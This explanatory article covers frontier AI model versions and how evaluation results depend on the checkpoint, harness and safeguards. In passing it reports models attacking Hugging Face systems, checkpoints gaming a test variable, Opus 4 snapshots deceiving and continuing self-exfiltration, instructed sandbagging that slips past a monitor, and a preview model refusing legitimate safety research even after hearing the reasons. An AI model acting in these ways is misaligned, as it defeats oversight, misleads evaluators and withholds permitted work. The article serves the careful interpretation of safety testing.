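# Model versions and internal deployments that public testers of frontier AI never see

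## The versions of a frontier model and who can reach each one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs through apps and programming interfaces (APIs), but customers reach only one of several versions. The developer also holds copies saved earlier in training, copies trained not to refuse, copies that run without filters, and models it may never release. These versions can share most of their training, or even all of their weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output), yet behave very differently. Anyone who tests one version, or reads about such a test, therefore has to work out how far the result applies to the others. The hidden versions also matter in their own right. The OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts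 AI models and data, in July 2026 were versions the public never had, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

### From pretraining to release

Take an imaginary model called Heron. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and the product of that stage is the *base model*. The base model already holds much of what later versions of Heron will know. It is a poor assistant, though: it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question, and nobody has yet taught it to decline anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes such models in its report on frontier mitigations as broadly capable but without built-in safety protocols. They are awkward to test, too. OpenAI left the base model out of its main comparison of GPT-4 versions because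 outside specialists had trouble drawing the relevant behaviour out of it, as a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) records. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release.)

The developer saves Heron's weights at intervals throughout training. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*, or snapshot, and testing starts on these well before Heron is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company generally evaluates several snapshots, then judges risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Checkpoints sometimes expose flaws in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that some interim checkpoints inferred how many correct answers each question in a protein-binding test had from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI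 has since decided to retire the test, partly for that reason.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer shows Heron examples of good answers, then rewards answers that people, or other models working from written principles, rate highly. *Refusal training* is the part of post-training that teaches Heron to decline harmful requests. Some of the examples pair a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, with a refusal, and the developer rewards Heron for refusing. Heron keeps most of the underlying knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum notes that current methods change surface behaviour without altering underlying capabilities, and that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens, can undo their effects.

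The developer also makes a *helpful-only variant* of Heron, which is trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. It uses this variant mainly for testing, because refusals would hide what Heron can do. The developer can make the variant by leaving refusal examples out of post-training or by training the refusals away afterwards. Names for such variants differ. OpenAI called one helpful-only checkpoint of Astra "bio-railfree", which doesn't make clear whether it would also have complied with requests for cyberattacks.

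The *release candidate* is the checkpoint that the developer intends to ship unless the last round of tests reveals a problem. If it does and the developer trains the model further, customers get a slightly different model from the one the testers had.

The *production system* that finally goes on sale is the released model plus its system prompt, harness, classifiers and monitoring. Any of these additions can change a test result even when the weights stay the same.

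A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer or a business customer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai app made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did over the API with no system prompt.

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Heron can only return text unless a harness lets it run code, search the web or hand parts of a job to copies of itself. Typing questions into a chat window is a very different test from the one OpenAI's experts ran when they set Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. They ran it in the company's Codex harness with web access and up to 64 subagents, and the first success took 29 hours.

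A *classifier* is a separate model that can block, flag or reroute what it reads. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it. For Astra, OpenAI runs fast classifiers that only check whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Whatever they flag goes to a slower reasoning model, which blocks answers that break policy. Some classifiers work from the answering model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside it, and can pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether it may continue.

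A *safeguard* is anything added to limit harm, including refusal training, classifiers, system prompts, monitoring, and limits on who has access. Some test results are labelled *pre-mitigation* or *post-mitigation*, meaning before or after safeguards were added, but these labels are close to useless unless the reader knows which safeguards they refer to. For example, OpenAI reports one set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, that it ran directly on Astra without the classifiers it uses in production. Those results are post-mitigation for refusal training but pre-mitigation for classifiers.

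Customers don't all get the same production system either, so two people who test Astra in the same month may well be testing different systems. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to add paid ChatGPT plans and the API over the following days. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk get a stricter refusal boundary on cybersecurity. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the user didn't intend, does not run on the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces.

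A *limited-access version* relaxes certain refusals or filters for people and organisations that the developer has vetted. Security professionals can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which permits defensive work that the standard system blocks. OpenAI has a similar programme for life-science organisations. In June 2026, Anthropic gave its versions separate names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It describes them as two configurations of one model, with Fable 5 for general use.

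Heron's developer will have trained other models alongside it, some as experiments and perhaps one that it would prefer to keep internal. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model only within the organisation that developed it. An *internal-only model* is one that people or systems inside the developer use and the public cannot, whether or not the company plans to release it. Heron was internal-only until launch day, and other models may stay that way. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, thought it likely that a growing number of systems, especially the most advanced, would be used only internally, possibly for as long as they were in service. Outsiders hear about such models when the developer chooses to tell them. In July 2026, Transformer reported, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. Outsiders had known that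 model only for its mathematics.

### Who can reach which version

*Privileged access* is access to models, reasoning, records or staff that ordinary customers do not have. The table shows the usual pattern for models whose weights the developer does not release. It generalises from what developers disclose, and a particular agreement can allow more or less access.

| Version | Public | Vetted customers | Outside evaluators | Government institutes | Developer's staff |
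|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Some |
| Training checkpoints | No | No | Sometimes, late ones | Sometimes, late ones | Some |
| Helpful-only variant | No | No | Sometimes, by agreement | Sometimes, by agreement | Some, mainly for testing |
| Release candidate | No | Occasionally, as early testers | Often, for a short period | Often, for a short period | Many |
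| Production system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited-access version | No | Yes, for approved uses | Sometimes | Sometimes | Some |
| Internal-only research model | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Some |

Open-weight models are the main exception because their developers publish the weights. Anyone can run the released model without the developer's classifiers, and people with modest skill and computing power can try to train away its refusals.

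A "yes" or "sometimes" in the table can cover different arrangements. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint, and two configurations with safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations, hired to attack the safeguards, used a testing API that gave feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, assessed how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, but it had limited testing time and could not complete the part that involved Astra acting as an agent.

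OpenAI limits staff access too. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can open them. It also restricted the use of Astra models for a period before making them broadly available inside the company as coding agents.

Even a tester with the right version may not see the model's reasoning. Current models can write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The unedited text is called the *raw chain of thought*, and the public usually sees only a summary of it or nothing. UK AISI found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, though compressed and with some phrases of unclear meaning. Through the user API, however, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

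### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A test of any of these versions may measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well the safeguards hold. People often confuse these three things, partly because a single transcript can look like evidence about all of them.

*Capability* is what a model can do when it tries and nothing blocks it. Measuring it takes *elicitation*, which means using prompting, tools, more computation or further training to get a model to show its full capability. The natural choice for this test is a helpful-only variant, or a late checkpoint with the classifiers off, in a good harness. Even then the score is a lower bound, since somebody else might elicit more. *Propensity* is how often a model does something, in stated conditions, without being told to. To measure it, the tester wants the version that people will use, in surroundings like those of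 actual use. A test of safeguards checks whether someone trying to get round them can succeed, so the tester needs the production system, or one layer of it if the aim is to learn about that layer.

OpenAI reports that Astra, under standard access, completes 2.4% of tasks that ask for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a security flaw by using it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completes 5%. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completes 92% and Sol 90%. The low scores under standard access are due to safeguards, so a tester who took them as a measure of capability would wrongly conclude that Astra is bad at writing exploits and worse at it than Sol.

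A model's propensity to misbehave can also differ sharply from its capability to do so. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems in an environment with a honeypot, a decoy target that they were not supposed to touch. At maximum reasoning effort and without the production cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the honeypot in 59.6% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra could attack the honeypot when OpenAI told it to for a separate experiment on monitoring, so its zero rate reflects its propensity under those test conditions. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

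Anthropic tested two versions of Opus 5 on harmful influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of running such an operation by itself, and the fully trained version refused the tasks. The refusals show what happens when a customer asks, but a reader also needs the helpful-only result to tell whether the model was unable to do the work or only unwilling.

Strong safeguards against misuse are weak evidence about a model's own propensity to misbehave. A classifier designed to detect weapons advice, for example, wouldn't necessarily flag a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. For Astra, OpenAI runs a separate monitor for this kind of misbehavior.

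The questions depend on each other in one respect, because a capability test assumes that the model is trying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately, or sandbag, on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged questions. The experiment measures an ability and isn't evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to. But if a model did have that propensity, its capability scores would be much less reliable.

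According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers following their safety frameworks typically assess first whether a model has a dangerous capability and then, if it does, whether the mitigations reduce the risk enough.

### The GPT-4 comparison and current practice

OpenAI publicly compared two versions of a model as early as March 2023, in its system card for GPT-4. It had fine-tuned "GPT-4-early" to follow instructions, while "GPT-4-launch" had further training to be helpful and harmless. More than 50 outside experts took part in the wider testing effort, working with early versions and with precursors of the launch model. OpenAI often used the early version when discussing risks because, it said, that version reflected GPT-4 with minimal safety mitigations. Helpful-only variants now serve roughly the same purpose.

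In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-4-early was asked where to find unlicensed guns for sale. It named a website and added tips on dealing with sellers, while GPT-4-launch apologised and declined. Neither answer shows whether the launch version still had the information, or how hard a customer would have had to work to get it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had cherry-picked the examples, so they illustrate a difference between the versions but cannot be used to measure its size. Some properties hardly changed; for example, both versions reinforced social biases. Testing the launch version would therefore have given a fair idea of the early version's biases, but a very poor idea of how it answered questions about illegal guns.

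Today's cards cover more than two versions. Results in the Opus 5 card describe the final snapshot with safeguards unless the text specifies otherwise. In the Astra card, the version changes from one test to the next, even among tests by a single evaluator. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's tests, the pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on a virology test, the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from papers, and a configuration with safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought Astra should refuse.

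## Finding out which version a published result describes

A published score applies to one checkpoint in one setup. Testers often give these details only in a footnote or a figure caption, and people who quote the score tend to drop them. Before applying a result to another version, a reader should write down the items in the table and put "not stated" for any the source omits. Several of the mistakes described below came from filling such a gap with the likely answer.

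| Record | What is uncertain without it |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint, and the date of the test | Whether the result describes the released model or an earlier one |
| Any training after that checkpoint | Whether the behaviour survived into the release |
| Which safeguards were on | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or a filter |
| System prompt and harness | Whether a customer with a different setup would see the same thing |
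| Reasoning budget and number of attempts | How much of the score came from extra computation |
| Who ran the test, and who chose what to publish | Whether less flattering results exist |

The quickest way to start reading a system card is to look for the sentence that says which model version its results describe by default, like the one in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic included a similar sentence in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4. The reader then has to check each test for exceptions. A launch summary is not a substitute for the card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour, and describes the safeguards, but does not name the checkpoint used in the comparisons. For that, a reader has to open the full system card.

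The safeguards entry matters even when safeguards barely change the overall score. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on tens of thousands of prompts that plainly broke its rules. The model gave harmless responses 98.43% of the time, or 98.76% with an additional set of safeguards. But when Anthropic reran the biology prompts, the additional safeguards blocked every harmful response. Someone who saw only the 98.76% figure couldn't tell how much of the refusing the model did by itself.

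### Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4

Opus 4 shows how much a model can change between a test and its release. Early snapshots readily followed harmful system prompts. When Anthropic told them to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identity information. In another test, a system prompt made the model a medical advice app that sold sham products. The early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

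Anthropic traced part of the problem to having mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and it needed several changes to its training to fix the behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that an early version had the problem, but credited the improvement to the restored dataset alone.

Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it internally or externally. Anthropic thought the findings were largely, but not entirely, due to the snapshot's deference to system prompts, since most of Apollo's tests used prompts that asked the model to pursue a goal "at any cost".

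Apollo's result does not establish how the Opus 4 that customers got would behave, because Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model. Anthropic believed that the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios, based on similar scenarios it had explored with its own automated audit tool. That is reasonable evidence, but it comes from the developer and from different tests. It is therefore wrong to cite Apollo's warning as a finding about the released model, or to say that retesting cleared that model.

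Readers also can't assume that later training fixed everything. Once Opus 4 believed it had begun a viable attempt to copy its own weights out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added targeted training against this only very late, and says the behaviour is still largely present in the final model. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate threat, because it trusted its security and because the model rarely started such attempts.

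Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4 did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomy. To be conservative, it gave its decision-makers a report with all the scores any snapshot achieved. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but such a report describes the product poorly because its best scores may reflect a combination of abilities that no single snapshot had.

Developers also update models after release without repeating every test. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its rules required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. That meant at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in training efficiency), or six months' accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. For a smaller update, Anthropic could base part of the safety case on tests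 of the model's predecessor.

### UK AISI's test of a pre-release Opus 4.5

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. The four models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, labelled Opus 4.5 Preview in the paper.

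The researchers built a mock version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by inspecting the real product's tools and requests. They told each tested model that it was working inside Anthropic. A second model, Sonnet 4.5, played the human user and invented the tools' output. Each scenario specified a research goal, a method, whether the research would change the tested model or another one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. A model might object to some of the goals, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report suspected wrongdoing. If the tested model refused or suspected a test, Sonnet 4.5 could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

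An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. The researchers read some of these and judged every one they read to be a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing the task in a less than ideal way. They couldn't completely rule out that some of this was sabotage, so the finding is "no confirmed instances" rather than "no sabotage".

Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help, mostly because of the purpose of the research. For example, they objected to weakening self-preservation in certain circumstances, or said that a model should not take part in its own training. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. Refusals also occurred in ordinary work at the institute. When a researcher wanted help editing transcripts so that models would report being in real use during tests, Opus 4.5 Preview refused even after reading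 a document on why the research was important. Refusing openly isn't sabotage, but it gives the tester little evidence about what the model would have done had it accepted the task, so the refusals narrow what the sabotage result covers.

The models might also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers ran ordinary coding tasks through the mock Claude Code, models could barely tell the transcripts from the institute's real Claude Code records. The best, Opus 4.5 Preview, got 62% right, against 50% for guessing. Models spotted the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it wouldn't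 get caught.

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers could read the Anthropic models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's.

This study used three versions of Opus 4.5. The researchers chose some of the research goals after working with a checkpoint earlier than the Preview, then ran the main tests on the Preview. For one comparison of how realistic the transcripts looked, they used the released Opus 4.5 "due to availability issues", according to a note under a figure. The Preview and the released model gave very similar results on other measures of whether a model can recognise a test. This supports the substitution, but it doesn't show that the two would behave alike when they had a chance to sabotage something.

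### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

The same model version can get different results on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model on the same set of games.

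The difference lay mainly in the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. The headline scores come from different reasoning settings as well, so the fairest comparison holds the setting fixed:

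| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The effort setting mattered a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. A reader who saw only the adapter results might wrongly conclude that reasoning effort also makes little difference to Astra in plainer setups.

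ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it, so neither score is the "true" one. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gap. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that Sol's score also depended on the setup. The two settings retained Sol's reasoning and condensed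 its conversations.

A quotation can also omit the harness. On its launch page, OpenAI quotes the head of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. That result came from the adapter at maximum effort, but the quotation omits both the adapter and the effort level.

### Two older cases: o3 and Llama 4

OpenAI's o3 is an example of several items on the checklist changing together. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that a preview of the model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the computation. OpenAI had trained this preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set.

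ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. It could take images as input, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and users could not buy the amount of computation that the preview had used. OpenAI also said that it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. These scores cannot show how much each difference contributed to the drop. The label "low" also changed meaning, from six samples per task for the preview to a limit on the length of reasoning for the released model.

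The high setting might have narrowed the gap, but the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks at that setting. It got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the answers that came back quickly were more often correct and the missing tasks tended to be harder.

Meta chose a special version of Llama 4 Maverick for testing on LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. In its April 2025 announcement, reproduced on the blog of the software developer Willison, Meta said Maverick offered excellent value, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess.) Meta disclosed that the entry was experimental, but readers had to notice the phrase and realise that it meant a different model from the one they could download.

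The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The article also points out that score differences between models are often marginal, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality. In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its own policies.

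In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted as many as 27 private Meta models on the LMArena leaderboard in a single month before the Llama 4 release. LMArena let some developers test many variants and publish only the scores they liked. If a developer enters 27 equally good variants whose scores differ only because of chance in the voting, the best of them will on average score about two standard errors above its true level. The developer therefore gains an advantage without improving anything. Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect this statistical objection. The team also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use through the API.

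### How long outside evaluators have before release

Outside evaluators usually work before launch, while the developer may still be training the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most convenient list of dates. miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it and asks readers to consult the original documents. The entries below are claims from that list, so it is worth checking the system card or evaluator's report it quotes before relying on one. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models work autonomously.

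| Model | Evaluator | Time listed | Version listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days of access | An earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, with access from 4 weeks before release | First checkpoint received 10 July 2025; release on 7 August |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Access from 7 days before launch | An early snapshot |
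| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |

For comparison, the list quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only METR's work on GPT-5 comes close to that. But the list leaves out the many models for which nobody published a duration, so it can't show what is typical. Testing time can also be shorter than the access period, since an evaluator who receives a model a week before launch may have to report in less than a week.

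Testers who have too little time can end up with no finding to publish. According to the list, Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop. The lack of an Apollo warning about Opus 4.6 is therefore not evidence about the model either way.

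No entry in the table lists the tested version as final, and several list it as earlier. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an outside evaluator's pre-release result describes an earlier checkpoint unless someone states otherwise. The next step is to check whether the developer or the evaluator repeated the test on the final model. For Apollo's tests of Opus 4, Anthropic said it had no results from repeating them on the final model.

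### Wording a claim to match the test

An accurate summary of the UK AISI study would be "In simulated coding work inside an AI company, UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, though the model frequently refused the tasks." Shortening this to "UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 does not sabotage safety research" replaces the snapshot with the released model and turns a result from a limited set of scenarios into a general fact about the model's behaviour. It also leaves out the refusals, so a reader would assume that the model had completed the tasks honestly.

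## Measuring capability with refusals and filters removed

To measure what a model can do, a tester has to keep refusals and classifiers from hiding it. A developer can run the test with the classifiers off, but refusals are harder to remove because the tendency to refuse is in the model's weights.

### Making and using a helpful-only variant

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may have no saved copy of a model from just before it learned to refuse, since the developer may train the model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. The developer then has to build a helpful-only variant for testing. One way is to fine-tune the model on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then reward compliance in further training.

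Leaving refusals out of instruction training doesn't always stop a model from refusing. In 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two schemes that support AI safety work, trained several base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths conversations. Some of these models still refused many harmful requests, plausibly because their pretraining text already contained many examples of AI assistants refusing.

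Testing a helpful-only variant is therefore different from testing an ordinary model with its classifiers off, although people may describe both as "without safeguards". The table shows what each combination is good for.

| Model | Classifiers | Main use | What can hold the score down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Off | Measuring capability | Leftover refusals, weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance |
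| Helpful-only | On | Finding out what the classifiers catch once refusals have failed | Blocked answers, and everything that affects a helpful-only model |
| Ordinary | Off | Finding out how well refusal training works by itself | Trained refusals, weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance |
| Ordinary | On | Testing what a customer can get | Trained refusals, blocked answers, weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance |

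Limited-access versions are not helpful-only either. Anthropic lifts some safeguards on its Mythos models for trusted partners, but reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version to test whether the model could run an influence campaign. A vetted customer with access to Mythos 5.1 would have had trouble repeating that test.

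Testers who remove a model's refusals and filters also need to contain it more carefully, especially if it has tools. OpenAI learned this when models in an internal cyber test attacked Hugging Face.

### The arithmetic of refusals

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The model refuses 60 of them and solves 12 of the 40 that it answers. More generally, if it refuses a share *r* of the tasks and solves a share *s* of those it answers, the observed score is

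(1 − *r*)*s*.

Without refusals, the model might have failed all the refused tasks or solved all of them. Provided its other answers stay the same, its score would therefore lie between

(1 − *r*)*s* and (1 − *r*)*s* + *r*.

Here *r* is 60% and *s* is 30%, so the observed score is 12% and the range runs from 12% to 72%. The range is always *r* wide, however well the model does on the tasks it answers.

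Excluding the refused tasks gives a score of 30%, which is the model's real score only if the refused tasks are as hard for it as the ones it answered. If it would have solved a share *t* of the refused tasks, its score without refusals would be (1 − *r*)*s* + *rt*, where *r* is the share of tasks it refused (60%) and *s* is its score on the rest (30%). That comes to 18% if *t* is 10%, and 42% if *t* is 50%. The test doesn't measure *t*. The refused tasks might be harder because they are closer to real weapons work, or easier because they are blunt requests for well-known facts.

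A tester who counts refusals as failures would report 12% here, while one who excludes them would report 30%. Either method is acceptable, but readers need to know which one the tester used and how many tasks the model refused.

Repeated attempts help when the model refuses at random. If it refuses each attempt with a probability of 60%, it will refuse all five attempts at a task only about 8% of the time. But if it always refuses the same 60 tasks, repeating them won't narrow the range of possible scores.

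The condition that other answers stay the same can also fail, because training a helpful-only variant may change how well it does on tasks the ordinary model already attempted. Some refusals are hard to spot, as when a model gives a vague answer instead of declining. If the tester records these as failures of ability, the measured *r* and the upper end of the range will both be too low.

For a current model, the range between the lower and upper bounds on capability can be so wide that it is almost useless. GPT-6 Astra refused requests 82.9% of the time in SecureBio's test, so the bounds for those requests would be about 83 percentage points apart. SecureBio therefore needed the helpful-only checkpoint as well.

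### Publishing results from before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers should publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation test results. Pre-mitigation tests estimate how much harm someone could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the weights, and post-mitigation tests estimate how much they could do while the safeguards are in place. If a model is capable and refuses reliably, the developer might safely sell access through an API but should not release the weights. A model that is incapable but rarely refuses may be safe today, but the same safeguards would be inadequate for a stronger successor.

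To show how this would work, the researchers tested four models that were prominent at the time. They had no access to helpful-only variants, so they measured capability with roughly 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark. The questions relate to dangerous knowledge but are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them. To measure safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

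| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on the knowledge test alone, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. It complied with 50% of the 39 requests, with a sampling error of about 16 percentage points either way, while the other three models each complied with about four to six. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to put down to chance, but the sample is too small to rank the other three.

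*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025) uses limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance to illustrate possible decisions. Under those limits, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards, and o1 would be suitable for controlled API access if OpenAI kept the weights secure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with broader access. The paper describes the limits as arbitrary, and all four models would pass on capability if the accuracy limit were 80%. I would not put much weight on the suggestion about broader access, since it relies on one multiple-choice test that can only give a lower bound on dangerous knowledge.

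One objection to the proposal is that a developer needs only one convincing reason to think a model is safe, either that it lacks the dangerous capability or that it reliably refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that knowing both is still useful for planning, because safeguards can fail and later models will be more capable. Another objection is that a helpful-only variant would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend strict security. They also acknowledge that their proposal mainly concerns misuse, and that capability tests may reveal little about a model that deceives its testers.

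METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds a reason to tell the public, as well as governments, what helpful-only models can do. People who know that such a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can be suitably suspicious of the images they see, which would make it harder for someone with access to the model to fool them.

In early 2025, few developers published results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons-related capabilities, but had not reported how often those versions refused or how the models performed with safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta published one sentence about its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 and did not make clear which version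 it had tested. Outside evaluators mostly tested released models.

OpenAI and Anthropic now report more. SecureBio's results in the Astra card cover both a helpful-only checkpoint and a configuration with safeguards, but they come from different tests, so the scores can't be compared. Anthropic's influence-campaign test of Claude Opus 5 is closer to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, because Anthropic reports results for the helpful-only and fully trained versions on the same evaluation. The only Google model the 2025 review describes is Gemini 1.5, so the review isn't evidence of how Google reports on its current models.

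### Problems with helpful-only variants

A helpful-only score may not show the most a model can do, partly because the variant may still refuse. Bowen and colleagues noticed that Meta's cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" still ran into persistent refusals. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers found that a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and that a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. Testers should therefore count refusals even when a model is labeled helpful-only, and apply the same arithmetic to them.

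The researchers also examined a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 and two altered versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. They found side effects that went well beyond compliance:

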